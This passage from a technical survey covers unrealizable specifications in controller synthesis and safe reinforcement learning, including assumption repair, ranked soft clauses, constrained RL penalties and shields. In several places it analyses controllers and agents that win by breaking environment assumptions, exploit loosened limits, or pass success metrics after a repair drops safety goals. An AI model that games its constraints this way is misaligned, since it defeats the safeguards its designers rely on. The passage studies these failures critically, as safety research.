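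For the arbiter, this preference seriously weakens the lock clause, which then protects the bus only while no device requests it. The recorded run was a single step with the bus locked and no requests, and the extra assumption fits that step closely. As soon as a device requests the bus while it is locked, the assumption fails, and from the next step at the latest the arbiter may grant access to the locked bus. With GF a alone, the lock clause would always apply. Comparing the guarantees before and after the repair still shows no change.

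### Checking assumptions before relying on them

A simple test for sabotage is to swap the roles and check whether the environment can satisfy its assumptions however the controller behaves. If it can, no controller can force it to break them. Chatterjee and colleagues require every assumption they compute to pass this test, and Bloem and colleagues (2014) describe it as a guideline from earlier work on event-based controllers.

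| Assumption | Can the environment always satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| There is never a cancel. | yes |
| High water and methane never occur together. | yes |
| The bus is unlocked again and again. | yes |
| Whenever the arbiter grants access, the bus is unlocked. | no, because the arbiter chooses after seeing the lock |
| Requests come again and again, but never twice before a grant. | no, because the controller may never grant |

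As the first two rows show, the test can establish that the environment is able to satisfy an assumption, but not that a real mine or a real user does. Bloem and colleagues also call the condition rather strong. The test rejects the last row, which describes a reasonable way for a client to behave towards a controller that does its job.

An assumption can mention the controller's variables without being faulty. The forklift example in *Spectra* assumes that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the motors are stopped, and the mine pump's drainage assumption mentions the pump. In both, the controller acts and then the environment determines whether the assumption holds, whereas in the arbiter's assumption the controller moves last.

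Tools can also check directly whether a specification is well-separated. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) distinguishes several ways in which a specification can fail to be well-separated. The students in Ma'ayan and Maoz's course often noticed this fault only when they ran the controller.

The lift in Georgescu and colleagues' appendix is a candidate for this check. Four of its assumptions together state that the lift is on exactly one floor, but the controller sets the floor variables. In the 2011 paper by Bloem and colleagues, the rule against being on two floors at once is a guarantee. Making it an assumption lets the controller win by breaking it. At the second step, the controller can set "floor 1" and "floor 2" to true together, which no guarantee forbids, and after that it never has to answer a call. This would be enough to explain why all 21 candidate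 repairs that the search tried for the lift were realizable, since it works whatever a repair does to the assumption about the buttons that the recorded run broke.

Other researchers change the synthesis algorithm so that it does not return such controllers. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2018) write that synthesis tools often produce strategies that actively prevent an assumption from holding, and they add a requirement called non-conflictingness to rule this out. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where they could. They also present faster ways to detect non-well-separated specifications, and report that both the synthesis and the detection were effective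 on benchmarks from the literature.

In the request-and-grant example with "eventually", a kind controller has to grant requests, because otherwise it prevents the environment from keeping its assumptions. No kind controller exists for the arbiter under the assumption that the bus is unlocked at every grant. Such a controller would never grant while the bus is locked, so it would fail if the bus stayed locked forever. The seemingly repaired specification would therefore be unrealizable again, which is the more useful result for its author.

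Removing assumptions that a specification doesn't need also leaves fewer ways for its guarantees to lapse. Shalom and Maoz study this in *Which of My Assumptions Are Unnecessary for Realizability and Why Should I Care?* (2023), and Georgescu and colleagues suggest using such techniques before searching for repairs. The order of removal can matter, as the arbiter's final repair shows if "so far" includes the current step. If a tool first tries removing the extra assumption about locks and requests, the specification stays realizable, and the sound assumption GF a remains. If it first tries removing GF a, the specification also stays realizable, but only because the arbiter can now win by granting on a locked bus, so the tool would discard the sound assumption and keep the faulty one. Checking for well-separation after each removal would catch the mistake.

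None of these remedies helps when the environment breaks an assumption by itself, as it does in the mine. Bloem and colleagues (2014) describe two approaches for such cases. In *k*-resilient synthesis, the controller must still meet its guarantees if no more than *k* violations of the safety assumptions occur between sufficiently long periods without any. This is impossible for the mine pump, because no setting meets both clauses during a double hazard. Robust synthesis instead limits how badly the guarantees may fail in proportion to how badly the assumptions fail, for instance by counting the steps at which each is broken. For the mine pump, the best possible ratio is one broken guarantee for each double hazard. A controller with that ratio obeys both clauses again as soon as the hazards no longer coincide, much as it would if one clause had an exception. But the ratio counts a step of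 flooding the same as a step of pumping in methane, so the controller may choose either.

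## Ranking clauses so that the least important gives way

An author who considers an explosion worse than a flood can rank the clauses accordingly in advance. Every clause stays in the specification as written, and the synthesis tool looks for a controller that breaks the less important ones when it cannot meet them all. Researchers call a clause hard if the controller may never break it, and soft if it may.

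A ranking also seems to save whoever writes the specification from predicting each conflict. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning manoeuvres for self-driving cars, points out that writing an exception for every situation where rules clash is cumbersome and often intractable.

### Grading how well a controller keeps a clause

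A tool that lets soft clauses break needs a measure of how well a controller keeps them. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, proposed one for clauses that start with "always". They developed it further in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019). If there are *n* soft clauses, each can earn these weights:

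| Grade | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The condition always holds. | G φ | 1 |
| From some step on, it always holds. | FG φ | n |
| It holds again and again. | GF φ | n² |

A controller gets a grade's weight only if every run reaches that grade. Reaching a strict grade also means reaching the looser ones, so a fully satisfied clause is worth 1 + n + n² in total.

In one example, a restaurant robot should serve each of two tables one step after a request, but it cannot be at both at once. Serving each table promptly again and again scores 4 + 4 = 8. Serving one table promptly every time and neglecting the other scores 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Dimitrova and colleagues add that some applications would need the opposite preference, and that reversing the order of the grades provides it.

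The tool searches for the best controller by fixing a maximum number of states and translating the problem into a formula of yes-or-no variables. A standard solver then satisfies all the hard parts of the formula and maximizes the total weight of the soft parts it satisfies. If the result is not good enough, the tool allows more states and tries again.

They tested this on a robot that guides visitors round a museum. The hard clauses require the robot to keep touring two exhibitions in order, and to visit the staff office, where the key is, before it first enters the second exhibition. Under the soft clauses, it should avoid the office, the library, and a passage between the exhibitions when the passage is occupied. The best controller with eight states scored 31 out of 39 and took about 16 minutes to find. The search for one with ten states timed out after an hour.

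With three soft clauses, a score of 31 can only be 13 + 9 + 9. The robot fully satisfies the clause about the library and repeatedly violates the other two. It keeps returning to the office, although it needs the key only once. Dimitrova and colleagues note that better controllers exist but need more states, presumably because the robot would have to remember that it already has the key.

In the museum test, the task is a hard constraint and the prohibitions are soft ones. The built-in grades encourage this because they apply to "always" clauses, the usual form of a prohibition. In the other test, a power network, the generator limits are hard and supplying the less important customers is soft.

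### The grades applied to the mine pump

Suppose the mine pump specification no longer assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and the water and methane clauses are both soft. The weights are then 1, 2 and 4.

| Controller | Methane clause | Water clause | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps when water is high and there is no methane | always | no grade | 7 |
| Never pumps | always | no grade | 7 |
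| Alternates between on and off during a double hazard, and otherwise obeys both clauses | again and again | again and again | 8 |
| Pumps whenever water is high | again and again | always | 11 |

The controller with the highest score runs the pump whenever water is high, even when methane is present. It scores highest because the drainage assumption lets the methane clause recover after two steps of pumping, whereas the water clause may never recover if the pump stays off. Reversing the order of the grades does not change which controller scores highest.

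Someone who knows the mine would make the methane clause hard. But then no controller can guarantee any grade of the water clause, because the environment can keep the water high and methane present forever. A controller that never pumps therefore ranks equal to one that pumps whenever it is safe, just as it does when the water clause is deleted.

The hotel robot has a similar problem if delivery is a hard clause and the hall clause is soft. If the builders may keep closing the corridor, the best grade the hall clause can get is "again and again". A robot that crosses the hall ten times a month gets this grade, and so does one that crosses it 300 times.

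Dimitrova and colleagues' 2019 paper also lets specification writers supply their own grades for a clause, each weaker than the one before. If the second grade of the water clause is "high water without methane requires the pump", the controller that never pumps no longer ties with the sensible one. However, the writer still has to predict the conflict.

### Promising goals and achieving them

In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) study tasks that end, using a version of temporal logic for finite traces. In their example, a robot should visit five equally valuable rooms but must first choose between two paths. One leads to Room 1. On the other, the environment sets a switch that sends the robot either to Rooms 2 and 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5.

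- Max-guarantee synthesis looks for the most valuable set of goals that the robot can promise in advance. It chooses Room 1, because the robot cannot promise any particular room on the other path. The goals it leaves out form the correction set with the smallest total value.
- Max-observation synthesis adds up the goals achieved on each run and maximises the total of the worst run. It chooses the path with the switch, which always leads to two rooms.
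- Incremental max-observation synthesis also maximises what the robot can still be sure of after every possible history. Suppose the robot has visited Room 2 and can go on either to Room 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5. Judged from the start, both routes are worth two rooms, because on other runs the robot gets only two. The incremental method chooses Rooms 4 and 5, for a total of three.

The difference matters more for prohibitions than one would expect from the room count. Under max-observation, a robot may obey one prohibition on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, depending on the environment, so nobody can rely on either. Cao and colleagues also describe a combination in which the specification's author names goals that must hold on every run and the tool maximises the rest. A prohibition that people rely on should be one of the named goals.

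The methods were tested on 1,145 unrealizable specifications from a synthesis competition, each with 2 to 50 clauses and a five-minute limit. Max-guarantee solved 1,060, and the three max-observation algorithms solved between 1,005 and 1,008. Max-observation achieved a higher value than max-guarantee on only 16 specifications. It can be slow because it has to consider many combinations, such as the 4,845 ways to meet 16 goals out of 20. The results show that the methods are practical, but they don't show which clauses the strategies gave up.

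Prohibitions are also weaker on finite traces, because a strategy succeeds as soon as some finite beginning of the run satisfies the clauses. A robot told to visit Room 1 and never enter the hall can enter the hall after its visit and still succeed. The mine pump would succeed after one step, since the first step has no hazards and satisfies every clause.

### When small weights add up

Cao and colleagues let users give each goal a weight of up to 1. Suppose the hotel robot's hall clause has a weight of 0.8 and three errands have a weight of 0.3 each. The corridor is closed, so every errand requires crossing the hall.

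| Errands waiting | Value of staying out of the hall | Value of doing the errands | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | stay out |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | stay out |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | cross |

Adding the third errand changes the robot's behaviour even though the weight of the hall clause has not changed. Each errand may come from a different member of staff, none of whom has compared its importance with that of the hall clause.

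To prevent this, the weight of a clause must exceed the sum of all the weights below it:

w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ

The same must hold for w₂ and the weights below it, and so on down the list. If every clause is either kept or broken, the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are enough. Adding a clause can break the condition, so the author must recheck the weights each time. Since Cao and colleagues cap the weights at 1, a safety clause with the maximum weight can outweigh three errands weighted 0.3 each, but not four.

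The condition is stricter when each clause can be met to several grades. Dimitrova and colleagues rank soft clauses by priority and state that any improvement in a higher clause should count for more than all lower clauses combined. Their weights do not achieve this, because they put the large weight only on the loosest grade. For example, with two clauses of three grades each, the higher clause has weights of 1, 1 and 4, and the lower one has 1, 1 and 1.

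| Outcome | Higher clause | Lower clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher clause always kept, lower clause given up | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Higher clause kept only again and again, lower clause always kept | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The solver would therefore repeatedly break the more important clause for the sake of the less important one. Giving each of the higher clause's three grades a weight of 4 corrects this, with totals of 12 and 7. The weights then grow by a factor of four with each clause, so the top clause of ten needs a weight of 262,144.

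### Strict orders for self-driving cars

A strict order compares two plans on the most important clause, and on the next clause only if they tie, instead of using weights. This order is also called lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary. Researchers in robotics have used rankings for over a decade to find plans that break the rules as little as possible. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes the aim as meeting the most important parts of a mission even when the robot must temporarily break lesser rules. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a version with a penalty for each rule.

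Strict orders can be too sensitive to small differences. Halder and colleagues compare two plans with costs of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the more important clause comes first. The first plan wins because its first cost is 0.001 lower, even though its second cost is 98 higher. To avoid this, they group costs into bands, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 kilometre per hour can count as the same violation.

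The running example is a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in the lane. Collisions have two bands (0 and 1), progress has seven and lane-keeping has four. With so few bands, weights such as 32, 4 and 1 again preserve this ranking.

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Lane | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
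| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest and does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Keeps to the lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The bands also open a loophole. The top band has no upper limit, so every collision gets a penalty of 1, however severe. If no manoeuvre avoids a collision, the choice depends on progress, and a car that brakes hard may score worse than one that does not. Dividing collisions into more bands by severity would help. Halder and colleagues also want an operator or an automatic check to approve every intentional violation, with a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is not given.

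A rulebook ranks rules but, unlike a strict order, may leave some pairs unranked and give others equal rank. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced rulebooks for self-driving cars, arguing that a car may have to break a rule for the sake of something more important. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of ranking collision avoidance strictly above the correct use of turn signals. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

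If a rulebook leaves the water and methane clauses unranked, then when both hazards occur, letting the mine flood and running the pump despite the methane are both optimal. An algorithm still has to pick one. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, first extends the rulebook to a complete order and correctly notes that the best plan under any consistent extension is also optimal for the original. But whoever chooses the extension, perhaps a programmer who lists the clauses alphabetically, decides whether the mine floods or risks an explosion.

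Wongpiromsarn also gives each rule a threshold of acceptable risk. A planner gains nothing from reducing a risk below its threshold, so it can move on to the next rule. This avoids sacrificing lower-ranked rules for a tiny gain in safety, but it also lets the planner take the full permitted risk each time. If the threshold permits a one in 1,000 chance of a collision at each merge onto a motorway, a car that takes the full risk every time has a 63% chance of at least one collision in 1,000 merges.

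### Stating how a task may be relaxed

Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, ask the user which changes to a task are acceptable and how bad each would be. Their example is a trip to the supermarket for bread and ice cream:

- Buying the bread at the local bakery costs 5.
- Buying the ice cream at the nearest shop costs 7.
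- Leaving out the ice cream costs 12.

If the supermarket has neither, the robot can use both substitutes, for a total of 12, or buy bread at the bakery and skip the ice cream, for a total of 17. The list protects the user better than deleting clauses would, because it has no option to skip the bread.

The planner adds these penalties to the length of the route. It skips the ice cream if going to the shop would add more than 5 to the route. Kamale and colleagues want the robot to make only necessary changes, and doing the task as stated carries no penalty. But the search minimises the sum, so a shorter route can outweigh the penalty for an unnecessary substitution. If the supermarket trip has a length of 30 and a trip to the bakery and shop has a length of 10 plus 12 in penalties, the planner chooses the substitutes, because their total is 22, even though the supermarket has everything.

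This matters most when distances are large. In tests on New York's road network, the penalties were 3 and 5, while route costs were in the tens of thousands. For two of the three tasks, the best plan had a lower cost when substitutions were allowed (22,746 against 28,996, and 78,199 against 81,844). Needless substitutions would explain this, although the two versions may also have used different locations. The search method adds a further risk because it gives up some accuracy for speed. In one test on a small grid, it chose a substitute with a higher penalty than necessary, and the total cost rose by 16.

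### Who sets the ranking, and what it leaves out

Rules for a car can come from traffic law, local culture or what customers expect, according to *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021). *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests starting from a partial order that most countries share and completing it for each jurisdiction through empirical studies or by learning from local data. An order learned where most drivers speed could rank the speed limit low. A carmaker that completes the order itself has a commercial interest in passenger comfort that pedestrians do not share.

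Whoever sets the ranking, a concern that is not on the list, such as the hotel's vase, has a weight of zero.

A soft hall clause can still protect the vase indirectly, and does so better than deleting the clause. Suppose delivery is a hard clause and each crossing of the hall counts as five extra minutes. The hall saves three minutes, so the robot uses the corridor when it is open and makes ten crossings a month instead of 300. The author need not define when the corridor is blocked, and the robot gains nothing by parking a trolley there, because the penalty for crossing the hall stays the same. But the five minutes reflect the price of cleaning a pale carpet. If the hotel buys a darker one and lowers the penalty to two minutes, the robot will take all 300 parcels past the vase.

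### Steering into a state that excuses a violation

If a planner compares complete runs under a strict order, it cannot gain by creating a situation in which it must break a high-ranked clause, because that run would contain the violation and rank below any run without it. This protection fails in several ways.

Many planners look only a short time ahead and then plan again. Suppose the hotel robot plans one hour at a time, with delivery ranked above the hall clause and speed below both. At the end of the day, leaving its trolley in the corridor saves a minute and breaks no clause within the hour. The next morning the trolley blocks the corridor, so the robot crosses the hall, because delivery outranks the hall clause. The log records a violation that was unavoidable by then, although the robot had caused it by leaving the trolley there.

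A clause that counts only as kept or broken no longer discourages violations after the first one. The robot in the example with three errands loses 0.8 when it first enters the hall, and every later crossing in the same run adds no further loss. A penalty for each crossing avoids this, but many small gains can then outweigh the penalty.

The protection also fails if the environment could force the violation anyway. Worst-case scoring then gives a controller that goes directly to the bad state the same score as one that avoids it for as long as possible, just as it gives the pump that never runs the same score as the sensible one.

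Making the clause hard closes all three gaps, provided some controller can satisfy it and the model of the environment is right. To guarantee a hard safety clause, a controller must avoid every state from which the environment could force a violation, and the synthesis tool computes those states in advance. Soft clauses don't require this, so an author who wants the robot to avoid limiting its own later choices has to add a separate hard clause, such as one saying that the robot never blocks the corridor.

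## Relaxing constraints for a learning agent

A synthesis tool needs a model of the environment to guarantee a hard clause, but developers of learning agents often lack one. They usually express clauses as costs that the agent must keep below a limit, or as a shield that blocks forbidden actions. Either kind of constraint can turn out to be impossible to satisfy.

### Penalties that keep growing

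In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward and also incurs a cost whenever it does something that the designer wants to limit. It should maximise the expected reward J while keeping the expected cost C at or below a limit d. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the limit with an adjustable penalty λ. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, training alternates between improving the policy on

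J − λ(C − d)

and adjusting λ, which tends to rise while the cost exceeds the limit and to fall otherwise.

If no policy can meet the limit, C − d is always positive and λ never stops rising. The reward then matters less and less, until the agent is in effect only minimising the cost. But λ also rises when the agent hasn't learned enough yet. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the constraint is a minimum reward, which an untrained agent cannot reach. λ therefore grows from the start, and its large values can make learning unstable. So a developer can't tell from a rising λ whether the constraint is infeasible.

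When two constraints conflict, satisfying one raises the penalty on the other. In the mine pump example without the assumption that high water and methane never coincide, one constraint limits the number of steps at which the pump runs in methane, the other limits the number of steps at which it is off in high water, and both limits are zero. When both hazards are present, the agent chooses the setting with the lower penalty. If it runs the pump, the methane penalty rises until it is the higher of the two. The agent then leaves the pump off, and the water penalty rises in turn. Whether the pump runs when both hazards are present therefore depends on when training stops.

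Some algorithms cap the penalty, as *CSPO* (2026) does. In the mine pump, both penalties would eventually reach the cap and cancel out, so the choice between a flood and an explosion would depend on the ordinary reward. If that reward counts only the electricity bill, the agent leaves the pump off and the mine floods. Adding both kinds of violation into a single cost has the same effect from the beginning, because when both hazards are present the agent commits one violation whether or not it runs the pump.

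Most of the theory assumes that the constraints can be met. Guarantees for these algorithms commonly require Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. *LOCU* (2026) calls the condition standard. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. When the constraints come from a fixed distribution, its method's total violation over T episodes grows only about as fast as √T, so the average violation shrinks to zero. This is possible only if some policy meets the limits, with or without room to spare, so the result doesn't cover limits that no policy can meet.

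When *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) cannot find an update that satisfies its constraint, it takes a step that only reduces the constraint cost and ignores the reward. This is a sensible way to recover from a bad step, but if the limit is out of reach, the agent may never return to its task. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) study robots that learn by copying demonstrations. They argue that hard constraints added for safety are sometimes infeasible and make training unstable, and they steer the policy towards the closest problem that can be solved. Their example is a simulated car with a limit on total acceleration and constraints that protect pedestrians. As with other methods that look for the closest solvable problem, the result depends on how one measures distance.

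### Loosening the limit

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two policies, one with a reward of 90 and a cost of 12, the other with a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. Suppose the agent has only these two and may choose between them at random at the start of each run.

| Limit on expected cost | Best expected reward | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | No policy meets the limit. |
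| 5 | 70 | Always the cautious policy |
| 8 | 78.6 | The costly policy in three runs out of seven |
| 12 | 90 | Always the costly policy |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 makes the problem solvable, and raising it further only lets the agent accept more cost for more reward. Because the limit applies to the average cost, an agent with a limit of 8 incurs a cost of 12 in three runs out of seven.

A looser limit also doesn't restrict when the agent may incur the cost. Suppose both hazards coincide at 1% of steps, so the mine pump's designer allows pumping in methane at 1% of steps. The agent can use that allowance when water is low and electricity is cheap, then leave the pump off in a double hazard if the reward favours that. An exception in the methane clause would have allowed pumping in methane only during a double hazard. Discounting loosens the limit further because later costs count less.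 With a discount of 1% per step and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted total, a single violation after about 460 steps is within the limit.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose how far to relax each constraint. The user sets a penalty for relaxation, and the algorithm maximises the reward minus that penalty. It stops where a little more relaxation would increase the penalty as much as the reward. They prove that relaxing a constraint never lowers the best achievable reward.

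The penalty for exceeding the limit must be steep even for small excesses. In the example, each extra unit of cost brings about 2.9 in reward. If the penalty for exceeding the limit by *x* is *x*², a small excess adds almost no penalty, and the agent does best by exceeding the limit by about 1.4. It then treats a limit of 4 as 5.4, although 5 would have been enough, and a limit of 8 as 9.4, although it could have met the limit. A penalty of 3 per unit would prevent the unnecessary excess in both cases. But a designer who doesn't know in advance how much reward a violation brings cannot easily choose such a penalty.

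### Shields with no action left

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) removes unsafe actions at every step and lets the agent choose from the rest. But Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) write in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that under most shielding techniques, some states have no action that meets all the safety criteria.

The clauses may conflict, as they do in the mine, or the shield may have checked too short a distance ahead. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the second case with emergency braking. A car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A shield that checks only the next tenth of a second covers two metres, so it permits full speed until a collision is unavoidable. Relaxing the constraint at that point would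 be the wrong repair, because a stricter constraint earlier would have kept the car out of that state.

Testing can miss states in which no action satisfies every rule. Kim and colleagues built a shield for a robot that navigates by laser distance readings. Some of its rules prevent collisions. Others stop the robot from repeating an action in a place where it recently tried the same one, because some agents moved back and forth under the collision rules alone. Near an obstacle, the two sets of rules can together rule out every action. With one setting of the repetition rule, the shield never ran out of actions in 500 test episodes, but a realizability check found that it could. Zero failures in 500 episodes is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 170. Kim and colleagues continued with settings that passed the check, relaxing the repetition rule while keeping the collision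 rules unchanged.

If the clauses really do conflict, the designer has to decide what the shield does when no action is left:

- **Use a default.** The shield in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) switches to a default policy when it has classed every action as unsafe. This permits whatever the default does, so it is only as safe as that policy is in the states where the shield fails.
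- **Let the action through.** The agent then does what its reward favours, exactly where the clauses conflict.
- **Compare with the best available action.** *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) measures each action against the safest one in the same state. The safest action always passes, so the shield never runs out, but "safest" may still be very dangerous.
- **Allow some probability of violation.** Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set a maximum probability *p* of breaking a safety clause during a run. Their shield tracks how much of this "violation budget" remains.

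Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits every policy that stays within the budget, so the size of the budget matters a great deal. Suppose even the safest policy has a 1% chance of violating the clause. If *p* is 1%, the agent must act as safely as possible. If the designer rounds *p* up to 5%, the agent may add up to four percentage points of risk wherever that earns the most reward.

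### Slack in the correction

Some shields adjust an action by the smallest amount that satisfies the constraint, and add a slack term so that the calculation always has a solution. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that the filter does not enforce the strict safety condition at any step where the slack is positive. The paper makes its safety claims conditional on zero or bounded slack, and reports how often the filter used slack, and how much, separately from the violations. *MROPE* (2026), a method for keeping drones apart, caps the slack and allows it only for later steps in the plan, never for the next one.

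*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) ties the slack to uncertainty. Several networks estimate how safe an action is, and σ measures how much they disagree. If the agent's proposed action misses the constraint by some amount, the formula in the paper leaves this fraction of the shortfall uncorrected:

(σ²/λₛ) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λₛ)

‖a‖ measures how strongly the action affects the safety estimate, and λₛ is the penalty on slack. With both set to 1, the shield leaves about 1% of the shortfall when σ is 0.1, half when σ is 1, and 90% when σ is 3. It uses slack even when full correction is possible. The argument for this design is that an uncertain estimate is a poor reason to override the agent, but an agent in an unfamiliar state may need the shield most. The Koopman filter takes the opposite approach to errors in its model and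 adds a safety margin.

### A shield that repairs its specification

In their 2025 paper on shields, Georgescu and colleagues change the specification while the agent is running. A checker monitors the environment and pauses the agent when the environment violates an assumption. As in the 2026 method for editing clauses, the repair changes the assumptions first, and the guarantees only if the specification is still unrealizable. A program that learns logical rules from examples proposes the changes. Once the specification is realizable, the synthesis tool computes a new shield and the agent continues.

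The repair method comes from Buckworth and co-workers, whose earlier repair of the bus arbiter dropped the ban on granting access to a locked bus. The method did better on the mine pump. It removed the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, and it narrowed the water clause so that the pump must run after high water only if there was no methane. Georgescu and colleagues explain that they assumed pumping after a methane reading to be highly dangerous.

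The experiment simulates a mine in which water flows in at changing rates and the price of electricity switches between 1 and 4. The reward subtracts the cost of pumping, the cost of switching the pump and a penalty for high water, and has no term for methane. The agents trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the hazards never coincide, then ran in one where they can. Figures for the learning agents are averages over ten random seeds.

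| Controller | Reward in deployment | Runs that met the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, shield enforces only the water clause | −669 | 0% |
| Agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Agent trained with a Lagrangian penalty | −691 | 1% |
| Agent, shield enforces both clauses but lets actions through in a conflict | −747 | 0% |
| Agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Agent trained with constrained policy optimization | −780 | 1% |
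| Agent, shield enforces only the methane clause | −814 | 0% |
| Fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

(One appendix describes the two single-clause shields the other way round, but the results for each clause show which one each shield enforced.)

The agent held only to the water clause earned 96 points more than the agent with the adaptive shield. This difference roughly measures the reward available for ignoring the methane clause. The water-only agent's shield overrode about 1% of its actions, so the water clause reduced its reward very little. A developer who chose between these shields by reward would choose the one that lets the pump run in methane.

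The 96 points don't isolate the clause's effect on reward, though. The agent that had to obey only the methane clause earned 49 points less than the one with the adaptive shield, which also had to obey the narrowed water clause. Removing a constraint could not reduce an ideal learner's reward, so some of the differences must come from how well each agent learned. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that enforcing the water clause sped up learning because the clause agrees with the reward.

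The two agents trained with constraints met both clauses in every training run but in only about 1% of deployment runs. They had learned to satisfy the limits in a mine where the limits never conflicted.

### What counts as success

The 100% score measures compliance with the repaired guarantees, because no agent could have met the original ones in a double hazard. The adaptive shield broke the original water clause after every double hazard, and this counts as success under the repaired guarantees.

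The ranking also depends on the choice of target. If the target had been the opposite repair, which keeps the water clause and lets the pump run in methane when water is high, the adaptive agent would have failed in every run with a double hazard. The agent whose shield let actions through in a conflict might have done well, since it broke the methane clause in every deployment run and its shield enforced that clause everywhere except in conflicts. That would have been worse for the miners, but the success rate would not have shown it.

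Georgescu and colleagues also tested the system on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. The original specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In deployment, once the level falls to 48, it uses two. The repair log shows that the system removed the assumption about the rate and deleted two goals, the repeated rescue of divers at the two deepest levels. (The main text calls this weakening.)

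The deletions follow from the specification's other assumptions. A full tank holds 64 units, which last 32 steps at the faster rate. The submarine moves four units of depth per step, so a return trip to the third level, at depth 68, takes 34 steps. But this assumes that the faster rate never ends once it starts. If the rate returned to normal whenever the submarine refilled, a tank would last 40 steps and the submarine could make the trip.

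A run in this test succeeds as long as the oxygen never runs out, so abandoning the divers doesn't lower the success rate. After 10 million training steps, the agent with the adaptive shield averaged 59 points over five seeds in the changed game and succeeded in every run. An agent whose shield had the repair built in from the start scored 76, but the difference was well within the variation between seeds. The two agents trained with constraints also succeeded in every run but scored only 20 and 22, because they had learned to play very cautiously. Unshielded agents and those with unrepaired shields scored almost nothing and nearly always ran out of oxygen.

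In both experiments the system gave up part of the task and kept the safety clause, but its proof of soundness doesn't require this. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits the recorded run, is realizable and permits everything the original permitted. A repair that dropped the methane clause would also satisfy all three conditions. A developer under pressure to deliver a working agent may well drop the safety clause, because the reward measures the task.

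An extension of the mine pump example avoids some of this pressure. Georgescu and colleagues add a goal that high water must always eventually clear. This goal is unrealizable if methane can persist forever, so they assume that two steps in a row without methane will keep occurring. No finite run can disprove this assumption, so the checker cannot trigger a repair and can only warn an operator when no such gap has occurred for a long time.

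### Asking which constraint may give way

An agent can ask before relaxing a constraint, as the robot does in Zhang and colleagues' 2018 work on side effects. Their method applies when the robot already has a safe route and may ask one question, about a limited number of features, to find a better route. It chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most the robot could lose by not asking a different question.

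Suppose that permission to dirty a carpet would save ten minutes, permission to move a box would save four, and the robot can ask about only one. If it asks about the carpet, it loses at most four minutes, which happens when the carpet is forbidden and the box would have been allowed. If it asks about the box, it may lose ten. So it asks about the carpet, even if almost nobody would agree, because the method doesn't factor in how likely a "yes" is.

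The 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues does use probabilities, and it applies when the robot has no safe route yet. Take two routes that both require permission for A. One also requires B, and the other also requires C. The robot keeps two lists:

- The routes are {A, B} and {A, C}. If each contains something forbidden, no safe route exists.
- The blocking sets are {A} and {B, C}. If each contains something permitted, a safe route exists.

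The blocking sets correspond to unrealizable cores and the routes to correction sets. The robot scores each possible question by the progress it expects on both lists:

score = P(permitted) × share of blocking sets containing it + P(forbidden) × share of routes containing it

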